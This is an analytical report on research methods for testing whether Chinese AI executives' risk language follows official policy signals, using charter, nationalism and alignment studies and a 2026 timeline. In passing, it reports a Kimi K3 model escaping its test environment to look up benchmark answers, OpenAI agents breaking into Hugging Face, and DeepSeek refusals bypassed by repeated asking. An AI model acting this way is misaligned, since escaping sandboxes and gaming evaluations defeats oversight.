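| Provision | State-owned adopters | Private adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Set up an internal Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Pay for Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| Board consults the Party committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
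| Chairman is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

Most private companies that adopted provisions accepted the symbolic ones and avoided those that would have given the Party a say in running the company. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that these companies were mainly signalling loyalty. Private companies were more likely to adopt provisions if a director or chief executive had held a government or Party post of some rank. Such connections had little influence on which provisions a company chose, according to *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

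For an AI company, the equivalent of a substantive provision would be letting a safety committee block a product launch.

In the charter study, the wording alone was almost enough to show influence, because companies would hardly have written the Party into their charters in those words without the model text. A study of AI risk will lack this advantage, because executives can worry about AI escaping control without any prompting from Beijing.

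Annual reports show slower changes in language. Yue, Zheng and Mao (2024), in *Firms’ Rhetorical Nationalism*, measured nationalist language in 41,285 reports from listed Chinese companies for 2000 to 2020. They used only the section in which managers discuss the company's results and prospects. To build a dictionary, they first took words from news articles about companies and nationalism and kept those that most of a six-person panel considered relevant. They then trained a program on the reports to find words that appear in similar contexts. After removing unsuitable words by hand, they had 100 words for each of four themes: national pride, hostility to foreigners, national revival and the company's role in that revival.

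They scored each section as follows:

score = 100 × Σ (TFᵢ × IDFᵢ) ÷ D, where IDFᵢ = ln(1 + N ÷ nᵢ)

TFᵢ is the number of times word *i* appears in the section, and D is the total number of words in the section. N is the number of sections in the collection, and nᵢ is the number that contain the word. The IDF term gives more weight to words that appear in fewer sections. In a section of 6,000 words, three uses of a word add 0.055 to the score if half of all sections contain it and 0.23 if 1% do.

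In a study of official phrases, this weighting would cause a problem if the researcher recalculated the weights every year. As more companies copied a phrase, nᵢ would rise and each use would count for less, so the phrase's spread would lower its score. The weights should therefore come from documents that predate the signal. If none of those documents contains the phrase, the researcher has to set nᵢ to 1 to avoid dividing by zero.

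The average score rose from 0.368 in 2000 to 0.725 in 2020, an increase of 97%, and companies in every province contributed. The score fell between 2002 and 2004, then jumped by 0.288 in 2005, about four-fifths of the net increase over the two decades. Yue and colleagues point out that the jump coincided with large anti-Japanese demonstrations. But all four themes rose together that year, including national pride, which is usually stable. Anyone who finds a similar jump in AI language should first check whether regulators had changed what the section must contain.

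Yue and colleagues have since extended the data to 2024, with about 61,800 sections, and published the dictionary and a program that scores a report automatically. A study of AI risk language could use their score as a control. If a company's nationalist language and its AI risk language rise together, the company may be becoming more political in general, and the AI signals may have had little influence on its AI risk language.

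Gong and Sun's finding that dictionaries reward slogans matters less in a search for copied phrases than in a study of what executives believe.

### Whom the language is for

Researchers disagree about the intended audience for nationalist language. Yue and colleagues found higher nationalism scores at companies with more individual investors and lower overseas sales. Companies with higher scores also tended to be more profitable the following year. Yue and colleagues suggest that companies use this language largely to appeal to patriotic consumers and investors. They found no overall link between the scores and government subsidies, but this finding is fairly weak because about a third of the subsidy figures were missing.

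Mueller, Wen and Wu (2025), in *Public Displays of Alignment*, treat the government as the audience for companies' language. They measured rhetorical alignment, or how closely a company's language resembles the Party's. Alignment was common but not universal, had increased significantly over time, and was stronger in state-owned and strategic sectors. Azpúrua (2025), in *For Companies in China, Political Loyalty Comes at a Cost*, dates the start of the increase to 2015. Unlike nationalism, alignment was associated with lower profits. It was also associated with better performance on political and social objectives.

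Both results may be correct, since patriotism can persuade people to buy products such as shoes, which Party language probably can't do. But they show that two reasonable measures of political language in Chinese companies can lead to opposite conclusions about profit. A study of AI risk language should therefore choose its main measure in advance and report the others alongside it.

Mueller and colleagues also used two natural experiments, in which outside events serve as the treatment. After events that damaged the Party's reputation, the share prices of aligned companies fell more than those of other companies. After regulatory inspections, companies increased their alignment. They interpret alignment as a kind of bargain in which a company commits itself to the Party's interests and the Party refrains from seizing the company's property.

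SCCEI's *Public Displays of Alignment* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Wen, compares this insurance explanation with two others. Alignment could be meaningless cheap talk, or companies could be hoping for favours. If it were only cheap talk, investors would have little reason to value aligned companies less when the Party's reputation suffers. A December 2025 version of the paper by Kang, Mueller and colleagues covers individuals as well as companies, which brings it closer to a study of executives.

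The inspection result is the best evidence in this literature that official pressure changes what Chinese companies say. It doesn't show that they respond to speeches, because an inspection puts much more pressure on a company than a paragraph in the People's Daily. A study of AI developers should still record when regulators inspected or summoned each company, or it may attribute a change that followed an August inspection to Xi's July speech.

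Kong and Shi (2024) offer a less cynical reading of similar data in *Policy perception of Chinese private firms and corporate investment efficiency*. They built a text-similarity index from forward-looking statements in the annual reports of private listed companies to measure how well each company perceived policy. Companies with high scores were more likely to invest efficiently afterwards, especially if they were short of finance, although larger subsidies probably weakened the effect.

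If the language were pure flattery, its link to better investment decisions would be odd. Some companies may sound like the government because they have read its plans carefully and expect to be affected. For example, an AI developer that describes testing before release in words close to a regulator's might be forecasting its own costs. Researchers should therefore record whether a matching passage describes the company's plans or expresses support for a policy.

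Researchers can also quantify official statements. Ito, Lim and Zhang (2025), in *Measuring Political Leader’s Geopolitical Risk Perceptions*, turned Xi's statements into an index of geopolitical risk and examined how it related to companies' investment in China. The index spiked in April 2016, June 2018 and April 2022. A monthly index of official concern about AI would be harder to build because the thirteen signals listed earlier fall in thirteen different months between April 2023 and September 2026, leaving 29 of the 42 months with none.

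### From thousands of companies to a dozen

These studies could find modest patterns because they covered thousands of companies. China has perhaps a dozen leading AI developers, and those that aren't listed don't publish annual reports for shareholders. In the charter study, almost 6% of private companies adopted the Party's wording. At that rate, the expected number of adopters among a dozen developers would be 0.7, with a 48% chance of finding none. A researcher could easily conclude that AI companies ignore official signals even if they respond as often as other private companies do.

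The average may understate how much AI developers respond to policy signals. Mueller and colleagues found stronger alignment in strategic sectors, and Beijing regards AI as strategic. The earlier studies don't show how large the difference is for AI developers.

Their subject was also easier to measure. Almost any Chinese annual report will contain something from a dictionary of 400 nationalist words, and errors in individual words tend to average out over thousands of documents. Only a few terms refer to loss of control, and a report may not contain any of them, so one new paragraph by one lawyer could double the industry's total.

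The practice of testing the measure itself can carry over to a study of AI risk language. Yue and colleagues checked that their score was higher in groups where they expected more nationalism, such as state-owned companies and those founded before 1992. They also compared private companies' scores with a survey of private business leaders, matched by city. The correlations were between 0.16 and 0.25, but none was statistically significant. Even with this much data, it was hard to show that the language in annual reports matched what business leaders said they believed.

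With so few AI companies, publishing results for each one makes more sense than relying on an industry average. Researchers can read every relevant passage, which nobody could do with 41,285 reports.

### Slow documents with several readers

Annual reports are slow to reflect events. Baidu filed its 2025 report on March 17, 2026 (Baidu, 2026). That report could reflect the Politburo study session of January 2026, because the company still had about two months to work on it, but not Xi's speech that July. Reports should be sorted by filing date, because sorting them by financial year would wrongly place the January session after the 2025 report.

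Companies with different financial years also get the same signal at different points in their reporting cycles. Alibaba's year ends on March 31 and Baidu's on December 31, so the July speech will fall within Baidu's report for 2026 and Alibaba's for the year to March 2027, which will come out later. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and doesn't yet have enough annual reports for a multi-year comparison.

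Companies discuss risk in these documents because securities rules require it. Baidu and Alibaba both file Form 20-F, the annual report that the United States requires from many foreign companies, and its Item 3.D is a list of risk factors. Companies applying to list in Hong Kong must also describe their risks. A company that leaves out an important risk may face a lawsuit or action by a regulator if investors lose money. Companies would therefore have reason to discuss AI risks even if Beijing had never mentioned them.

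The disclosures can be unflattering to the Chinese government. Baidu warns investors that Chinese government measures "could significantly limit or completely hinder" its ability to sell securities, and it is unlikely to have written this to please the Party. But Beijing has some influence over these documents. Since March 2023, mainland companies that sell shares abroad have had to file with China's securities regulator, so the lawyers who draft an offering know that Chinese officials may read it.

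The risks in such documents are mostly risks to the company. A draft listing document from January 2024 begins its list with complex and changing rules on cybersecurity, privacy, data protection and generative AI, which coders would mark as legal compliance. Another draft, from March 2026, lists the risk that flaws in AI or its misuse, whether real or perceived, could harm the company's business, its reputation and public acceptance of AI. This is closer to describing AI as dangerous, but the harm described is still commercial.

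A term search might find little. The opening passages of the risk sections in the four drafts mentioned here contain no instance of 失控, 可控 ("controllable"), 底線 ("bottom line"), 紅線 ("red line") or 對齊 ("alignment"). They contain 安全 twice, once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as a quality that customers want in a product. Three of the four say that some risks are beyond the company's control (控制). These statements are about business risks in general, but a program that searched for "control" near "AI" could easily count them as warnings about losing control of AI.

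These short extracts from four documents show why someone has to read each match, but not how often the terms appear in full filings.

### Comparing two years of filings

A researcher could begin with Alibaba, whose two most recent annual reports cover the years ending in March 2025 and March 2026. The table lists search terms to start with. The Chinese terms are in both simplified and traditional characters because Hong Kong documents use traditional ones, and a search for 底线 will not find 底線.

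| Simplified | Traditional | English | Likely false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 失控 | 失控 | loss of control, out of control | Control over subsidiaries; costs |
| 可控 | 可控 | controllable | Manageable costs; domestic supply |
| 底线 | 底線 | bottom line | Net profit |
| 红线 | 紅線 | red line | Limits on debt |
| 对齐 | 對齊 | alignment, misaligned | Managers' and shareholders' interests |
| 安全 | 安全 | safety, security | Cybersecurity; "securities", if the search uses word stems |

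Phrases like "loss of control" are particularly prone to false matches in the annual reports of Chinese internet companies. Baidu, for example, runs much of its mainland business through companies that it controls by contract, and warns that it may be unable to enforce those contracts. In such a report, "loss of control" could easily refer to a legal dispute rather than to AI.

The count then takes six steps.

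1. Keep one copy of each report. Baidu's *Annual Report 2023* for Hong Kong consists largely of extracts from its American 20-F, which take up about 240 pages. Counting both would double every mention.
2. Separate the risk factors from the managers' discussion of the business. Lawyers have the most influence over the risk factors, and the managers' discussion is closer to the texts that Yue and colleagues used.
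3. Remove tables, definitions and page headers, then record the number of characters left in each section.
4. Search for every term, read each match in its paragraph, and apply the codebook. Publish the rejected matches too, so that others can check them.
5. Calculate the rate and the frame share for each section and year, with the raw counts next to them. The document share becomes useful once the study includes several companies.
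6. Compare the two reports paragraph by paragraph, and label each risk paragraph as unchanged, edited, new or deleted.

The last step probably matters most, because companies reuse much of their risk wording from year to year. If a paragraph on AI misuse appears unchanged in two years' reports, it adds to both counts but doesn't show that the company responded to anything in between. A new paragraph shows that someone decided to add it. The researcher can then search for its wording in official texts and in American companies' filings from the same months. If the same sentence appears in the American filings, it more likely came from a law firm than from the Party.

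Matching exact official phrases is harder in these reports because the 20-F is in English. Where a company also publishes a Chinese version, the researcher should search that too. If the Chinese version is a translation, though, the translator may have chosen the official phrase.

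## Comparing statements before and after a signal

Annual reports come out too rarely to show how quickly companies respond to a signal. Speeches, interviews and product announcements have exact dates, so a researcher can compare statements made just before a signal with those made just after it. The three usual designs make different assumptions about what executives would have said without the signal. The designs are listed below from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones need more data.

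### Three designs

The simplest design compares the share of statements that mention a risk in the two periods. In an invented example, a researcher collects Chinese AI executives' statements about AI from the six months before a signal and the six months after it. Loss of control comes up in 10 of 80 statements before the signal and 21 of 84 after it, a rise from 12.5% to 25%. To judge whether chance could have produced this, the researcher divides the rise by its standard error:

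z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of statements. The result is 0.125 ÷ 0.060, or about 2.1. If the underlying share had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold.

That calculation treats all 164 statements as independent, but a founder who worries about AI in one interview will probably do so in the next. Suppose each speaker made four statements in each period, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. By the formula for effective sample size, each set of four counts as 4 ÷ 1.9, or about 2.1, independent statements. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.9, z falls to about 1.5, and chance would produce such a gap 13% of the time. The researcher would need about 280 statements in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from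 12.5% to 25%. If the same people spoke in both periods, comparing each person's statements before and after the signal could recover some of the lost precision.

Even a large z would show only that the share had changed. To attribute the change to the signal, the researcher has to assume that the share would otherwise have stayed at 12.5%, which is hard to believe when AI systems are improving every month.

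An interrupted time series assumes instead that the existing trend would have continued. The researcher calculates the share for each month and fits this model:

shareₜ = a + bt + c·afterₜ + d·(t − t₀)·afterₜ

In this model, a is the starting level, b is the monthly trend before the signal, c is the jump when the signal arrives in month t₀, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. The term "after" is 0 before the signal and 1 from then on. Suppose the 12.5% in the example averaged six monthly shares: 7.5%, 9.5%, 11.5%, 13.5%, 15.5% and 17.5%. If the share had kept rising by two percentage points a month, it would have averaged 24.5% over the next six months. The signal would then account for half a percentage point of the rise from 12.5% to 25%.

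This design needs far more data than the example has. With about 13 statements a month, a single remark moves the monthly share by seven or eight points, so six months can't establish a trend. The model also assumes that nothing else happened at the same time as the signal.

Difference-in-differences deals with part of that problem by subtracting the change in a comparison group that faced the same outside events but not the signal.

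| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI executives | 12.5% | 25% | +12.5 points |
| Comparison group | 10% | 18% | +8 points |
| Difference | | | +4.5 points |

That leaves only 4.5 points that the signal might explain. If the comparison group made 100 statements in each period, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +20 points, and accounting for speakers who appear more than once would widen it. The data are therefore consistent with either a large effect or no effect.

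The design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the signal. The researcher can check whether they moved together in earlier months, but that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to. The estimate also depends on whether the researcher measures change in percentage points or proportions. The comparison group's share grew by a factor of 1.8, and the same growth would have taken the Chinese executives from 12.5% to 22.5%, leaving 2.5 points to attribute to the signal instead of 4.5. The researcher should choose between the two measures before seeing the results.

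### Finding a comparison group

Every Chinese AI company can read Xi's speech on the day state media publish it, so none of them can serve as an unexposed comparison group. American AI executives are the obvious alternative because they follow the same technical news, but some events affect them more. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, American executives probably faced more questions about it than Chinese executives did. Subtracting the rise in American executives' risk language from the rise in Chinese executives' could therefore hide a real response to Xi's speech.

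Chinese executives in other industries, such as carmaking, work in the same political climate but pay less attention to AI accidents. Using them as the comparison group would probably exaggerate the effect of a signal, because it would not remove the influence of AI news. If both guesses about the direction of bias are right, the true effect lies between the two estimates, so reporting both would be more informative than reporting either alone.

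A third option is to compare the same executives' remarks on another subject, such as the cost of computing power. This controls for changes in how much each person speaks, though not for news about AI risk.

### Robin Li and the choice of window

Robin Li, chief executive of Baidu, spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on May 26, 2023. Most of the speech was about the benefits of large models, but Li also called for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* calls this the first public reference to loss of control by the chief executive of a major Chinese technology company, to its authors' knowledge.

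If the dates in the list of signals are right, the Politburo mentioned AI risks on April 28, 28 days before Li's May 26 statement, and the National Security Commission raised AI safety on May 30, four days after it. Li's statement therefore counts as following the Politburo with a 30-day window, but as following no signal with a 21-day window. A researcher who looked only at the May meeting would conclude that Li led.

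The wording is more helpful than the dates, because the Politburo spoke generally of preventing risks, while Li named a particular danger. Li raised that danger before any official on the list did. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, called for human control of AI that July, and said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi's initiative on human control followed in October.

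Li did borrow from Xi elsewhere in the speech. He wanted countries with advanced AI to write rules inspired by a "community of common destiny for humankind", one of Xi's foreign policy slogans, and Xi had sent the forum a congratulatory letter. Li most likely took up a concern already circulating among scientists and presented it in official language. Zeng Yi, an adviser to the Chinese government, signed an international statement on AI risk the same month. The Politburo's sentence may have made the subject safer for Li to raise, but showing that would require Li's remarks from before April 28.

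The right window length depends on the response being measured. An executive can repeat a phrase within days, but may not have another public engagement for two months, and a company needs longer still to set up a department. A longer window contains more statements but is also more likely to include other signals. For example, the framework of September 2026 came out 59 days after Xi's July speech, so a 60-day window around either date includes the other. The researcher should choose one main length for statements and a longer one for actions, then report whether other lengths change the result.

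### Leaks and early responses

Companies often know that a signal is coming. *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Chinese and foreign media had flagged Xi's appearance at the conference for days beforehand. Speechwriters at AI companies had time to add a paragraph about safety even if they did not know what Xi would say.

Some companies may have had information beyond the public signals. Trivium China discussed reports that the commerce ministry had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls on AI. Such talks are a form of official influence, but a list of public signals can't include them. If one of the three companies changed its language after the talks, the researcher might mistakenly attribute the change to the next public speech.

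Rules with a delayed start cause a similar problem. In April 2026, regulators issued rules on chatbots with human-like personalities, to take effect on July 15. Before that date, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all shut down the feature that let users create such chatbots, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from an Australian think tank. A study that used July 15 as the signal date would place this response in the "before" period and miss it. The closures are clear evidence that Chinese companies respond to binding rules, but they are little help in judging whether executives' speeches follow policy signals.

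One remedy is to exclude statements made in a set period before the signal. For the July 17, 2026 speech, this period could start on June 24, when Premier Li Qiang spoke at the Summer Davos meeting. It would also cover Xi's July 8 speech to scientists, in which he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes Xi's tone as moving from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Without the exclusion, early responses to the June 24 and July 8 speeches would raise the "before" share and make the July 17 speech look less influential.

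### Placebo dates

A placebo date is a day on which no signal came. The researcher repeats the whole comparison around many such dates and counts how often the change is at least as large as the one around the real signal:

p = (1 + placebo dates with a change at least as large) ÷ (1 + all placebo dates)

With 20 placebo dates, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and it occurs only if the change at the real signal date is larger than at all 20. If one placebo date shows a change at least as large, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095, and the result misses the 5% threshold.

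Twenty clean placebo dates would be hard to find here. With 60 days on each side, a placebo date must fall in a gap of at least 120 days between two signals. The thirteen listed signals have only five gaps that long, and none has room for two separate windows. With five dates, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. Cutting the window to 30 days on each side leaves room for 14 or 15 dates, depending on when the January 2026 study session took place, but the p-value still couldn't fall below 0.06.

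Overlapping windows would provide more dates, but the same statements would count in several placebo comparisons, so 20 dates would contain less information than the formula assumes. For this question, placebo dates are more useful for detecting a false result than for confirming a real effect. If the share of risk remarks rises by ten points around ordinary days in spring, a ten-point rise after a speech is no evidence that the speech had an influence.

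The researcher can also keep the real date and count a different term. If mentions of computing costs double after a speech about AI safety, the executives were probably just giving longer or more detailed talks.

Testing all 13 signals with all three window lengths would take 39 tests, and about two of them would pass the 5% threshold by chance alone.

### Company words and actions around July 2026

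Xi's speech of July 17, 2026 is recent enough to show what a real test would look like. The table separates what companies said from what they did. Like the earlier sample of statements, it is only a selection, so it cannot be used to calculate the shares needed for the three designs.

| Date in 2026 | Official signals and outside events | Company words | Company actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 12 Jul | Xi's warning to scientists, 8 Jul | Zhipu's founder defends openness in a memo | |
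| By 15 Jul | Chatbot rules take effect | | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent close custom chatbots |
| 16 Jul | 29 governments sign up to a China-led AI body | | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| 17–20 Jul | Xi's speech and the World AI Conference | Alibaba promises to make its Qwen-3.8 model open-source | |
| 14 Aug | Analysts report plans for security reviews of open models, 13 Aug | Zhipu cites its new model's hacking ability | Zhipu delays the model's weights |
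| 17 Sep | Framework 3.0, 14 Sep | Huawei's Eric Xu calls for speed and balance | |
| 13–14 Oct | Xi–Trump summit, by 15 Oct | ByteDance's AI unit calls safety a core capability | The unit sets up a safety department |
| 23 Oct | Draft export controls, mid-October | Moonshot says it will not push the limits of open models' hacking ability | Moonshot removes hacking material from training |

*Zhipu.* On August 14, four weeks after the speech, Zhipu announced that it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed this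 was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

The timing of Zhipu's announcement fits a response to Xi, who had called for measures to "prevent abuses and malicious use" (as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026), but there are more immediate explanations. The day before the announcement, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reported that Beijing was moving towards security reviews for open models with frontier capabilities. Zhipu may have been preparing for these reviews, and it was also one of the companies in the reported talks with the commerce ministry.

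American practice is another possible source for Zhipu's temporary restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* compares them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills. Zhipu's plan looks more like a temporary version of these rules than like anything in Xi's speech.

A two-week delay is also a small sacrifice, and Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to get better at finding vulnerabilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, later judged the released model's safeguards to be weak. The delay is therefore modest evidence that Zhipu took the danger seriously, and weak evidence that Xi was the reason.

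Moonshot gave up more performance by removing hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so without the cuts Moonshot would have ranked first among these open models on this test. K3.1 Pro still scored far higher than K3, which solved 33.3%.

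The announcement came 98 days after Xi's speech but only about a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. Despite the close dates, the draft probably didn't prompt Moonshot's decision, unless officials had consulted the company beforehand. Moonshot had to remove the material before or during training, so it probably made the decision before the draft came out.

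For actions, the date of the decision matters more than the date of the announcement, but outsiders rarely know when the decision was made. Moonshot could have decided at any point after K3's launch in July. During that time, K3 escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, and the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. Both events gave Moonshot a reason to show restraint, regardless of what Xi had said.

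Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, created a department whose work includes alignment, misuse and the risk of AI helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* reported the change on October 13, citing a newspaper's account of an internal email. The next day, Seed advertised for ten researchers and promised the team as much computing power as its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

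The department's remit fits recent official concerns. A Concordia AI brief of September 10 reported that China's AI regulator had flagged biological risks from AI and loss of control. The department's English name, Model-Alignment & Preparedness, suggests an American influence, since OpenAI has used "preparedness" for similar work since 2023. Some of the jobs are in San Jose, California, where ByteDance competes for researchers who know the term. The company could easily have been following both Chinese policy and American practice.

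A careless search would first find a different ByteDance department, called "AI data and safety" (AI数据与安全). 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动成立AI数据与安全一级部门* (2026) reported its creation on August 11, 25 days after the speech. The department mainly supplies training data for ByteDance's models, and the team merger that created it began in early June, before the speech. Neither its purpose nor its timing supports reading it as a response to Xi.

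Alibaba had the quickest apparent response. Xi endorsed "open source and openness" (开源开放) on July 17, and two days later Alibaba announced that Qwen-3.8 would be open-source, although Qwen-3.7 had been closed. ASPI notes that the slogan dates from a 2017 policy document and covers much more than AI models. A large company is unlikely to reverse its release strategy in two days, so Alibaba had probably made the decision earlier and may have timed the announcement for the conference.

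Strictly speaking, the statements from Zhipu, Seed, Moonshot and Alibaba are not executive risk language, because they came from company posts and announcements that do not name a founder or chief executive as the speaker, and none of the quoted passages mentions loss of control.

### What else happened that summer

AI-enabled hacking was already in the news before Xi spoke. On June 22, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was still debating at the time how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of security concerns. A Chinese executive who began discussing dangerous models in July could have been following that debate.

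China and the United States had also launched a dialogue on AI in May, according to Concordia AI, and the Xi–Trump summit followed in the autumn. Companies that hoped for looser American restrictions had a reason to sound responsible to Washington as well as Beijing. This could affect their English statements more than their Chinese ones.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), or on July 17, the day of Xi's speech, according to ASPI. DigiChina describes the release as "seemingly coordinated" with the conference. If it was, the launch and the speech are parts of one event, and no choice of window can separate their effects. The release of a powerful Chinese model would also have led journalists to ask other Chinese developers about safety.

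On the day of Xi's speech, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that open models trailed the best closed ones in offensive hacking by as little as four months. Both open models it tested were Chinese. The institute also found that users could get around DeepSeek's refusals by asking again. Any DeepSeek executive who discussed safeguards in late July therefore had reason to address that finding.

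A reasonable test of the July speech would compare statements from April 1 to June 23 with statements from July 21 to September 13. These dates exclude the two earlier speeches, the conference itself and the September framework. But they also exclude two of the three main safety actions, ByteDance's department and Moonshot's training cuts, which came in October. A longer window would include both, but also the framework, the summit and the draft export controls.

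### The calendar problem

The World AI Conference has taken place every July since 2023, and executives talk about safety there partly because the programme includes sessions on it. Sixth Tone (2025) reported that industry leaders at the 2025 conference, which Xi did not attend, were already urging developers to give safety, fairness and public benefit the same priority as innovation. If the share of risk remarks rises every July, comparing June with late July will show an apparent response whether or not a leader says anything new.

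The 2026 conference was unusually large. Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up* reports more than 1,100 exhibiting companies, prominent discussion of AI governance, and more attention to the risks of AI agents. The state of the technology explains some of that growth, and Xi's presence may also have contributed.

Other events also recur. A new framework comes out during cybersecurity week each September, and plenums usually take place in summer or autumn. Companies hold calls with investors when they report quarterly results, and investors mostly ask about money. These calls can lower the share of statements that mention risk, even if executives discuss it as often as before elsewhere.

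The usual correction is to use the same season in an earlier year as the comparison group. If the 10% and 18% in the invented example came from the same executives around the July 2025 conference, the same calculation would again leave only 4.5 points. The researcher should line up the years by the conference's opening day, because the conference ran from July 26 to 28 in 2025 and from July 17 to 20 in 2026. If the years were matched by calendar date, the first nine days of the 2025 "after" period would fall before that year's conference opened.

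This correction can remove too much. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference, so its July peak may have been partly a response to official signals. The period also includes only three earlier Julys to use as placebos, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/4.

Excluding conference statements avoids the seasonal peak more directly, but it also discards the speeches in which executives are most likely to repeat official language. The researcher should therefore report results with and without those statements. If the rise appears only at the conference, executives may just have been responding to the programme. That explanation would be less plausible if the rise continued in August interviews, where a journalist chose the questions.

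## What Concordia AI's reports and other trackers found

Nobody appears to have recorded, month by month, what Chinese executives said about AI risk. The closest substitute comes from Concordia AI, which published editions of *The State of AI Safety in China* in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026, and covers the months in between in a newsletter. Concordia AI counts safety papers systematically, but it selects executives' remarks because they are notable, so only the paper counts can show a trend.

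### The first two editions

The October 2023 edition covered governance, technical research, expert views, company practice and public opinion in about 160 pages. Concordia AI assessed companies by looking at the safety measures for their large models, the work of industry associations, and published principles. It found that Chinese laboratories were mostly passive about the dangers of the most advanced AI. Many had issued ethics principles since 2018, but these were general, and the tests they described in public dealt mainly with truthfulness and toxic content.

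Scientists had gone further. Some leading experts expressed worries as early as 2016, and by 2023 the most serious risks were a common topic of debate. Several experts were already applying "bottom-line thinking" to AI, so an executive who used that phrase after Xi's July 2026 speech could have learned it from them nearly three years earlier.

The May 2024 edition concentrated on "frontier" risks, which come from the most capable general models and from narrower systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Concordia AI left out military AI and most of AI security, which excluded much of what Chinese officials mean by 安全 (safety or security). An executive's statement that copied the official line on data security, for example, would probably not have been recorded.

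Concordia AI called companies' internal ethics and governance practices "largely a black box". Three developers, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu and DeepSeek, had explained how they made new models safe, but they wrote mostly about getting the models to follow human intentions and avoid harmful content. DeepSeek described alignment with human values as its ultimate objective, but its technical paper did not discuss any tests against safety benchmarks.

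The edition concluded that top leaders had not publicly prioritised AI safety any further. The government's annual work report for 2024 launched the "AI+" campaign without mentioning large models. Public materials on Premier Li Qiang's visits to AI laboratories contained one brief reference to safety, on a slide from the Beijing Academy of AI.

This conclusion was about domestic policy. The same edition's chapter on diplomacy covered Li's "red line" remark at Davos and China's signature of the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from Britain's November 2023 safety summit. In the list of signals, both entries between October 2023 and May 2024 were also addressed to foreigners.

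Some warnings also went from scientists to the Party. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote two articles in late 2023 for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's Publicity Department. He warned that artificial general intelligence could lead to human extinction. If officials and executives later used similar language, both may have taken it from scientists like Gao.

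### Alibaba's and Tencent's reports

In December 2023, Alibaba published a report that discussed frontier risks, and Tencent published one in January 2024. Concordia AI knew of no earlier major report on the subject from a Chinese laboratory. Alibaba covered robustness (how well a model withstands errors and attacks), building human values into models, and watermarking. Tencent included a full chapter on aligning large models with human values and noted the resources OpenAI was devoting to "superalignment", its project on controlling AI more capable than people.

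If companies wait for leaders to raise the priority of AI safety at home, these reports should have come after such a change. Concordia AI saw no such change, so the timing of the reports counts against this simple version of tracking.

But there were other official signals that autumn. Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later. Also in November, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a paper on governing large models that mentioned catastrophic results from loss of control and recommended value alignment, the subject of Tencent's chapter two months later. Alibaba and Tencent were also directly exposed to the international debate, since the British government listed both as summit participants.

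Alibaba's report came out six to eleven weeks after Xi's initiative, which is enough time to add a section but short for planning, writing and approving a whole report. Tencent's reference to superalignment suggests an American source, because OpenAI announced its project of that name in July 2023, before both Xi's initiative and the summit. Most likely, people at both companies were already following foreign research, and the events of the autumn made publication easier or more attractive. If so, neither company copied Chinese leaders, though Beijing's signature at Bletchley may have made the subject safer to discuss.

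A researcher could test this by searching both reports for the initiative's Chinese wording, especially 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control"), and by checking earlier reports from the same teams. If a Tencent report from the summer of 2023 covered alignment, official permission would be a weaker explanation.

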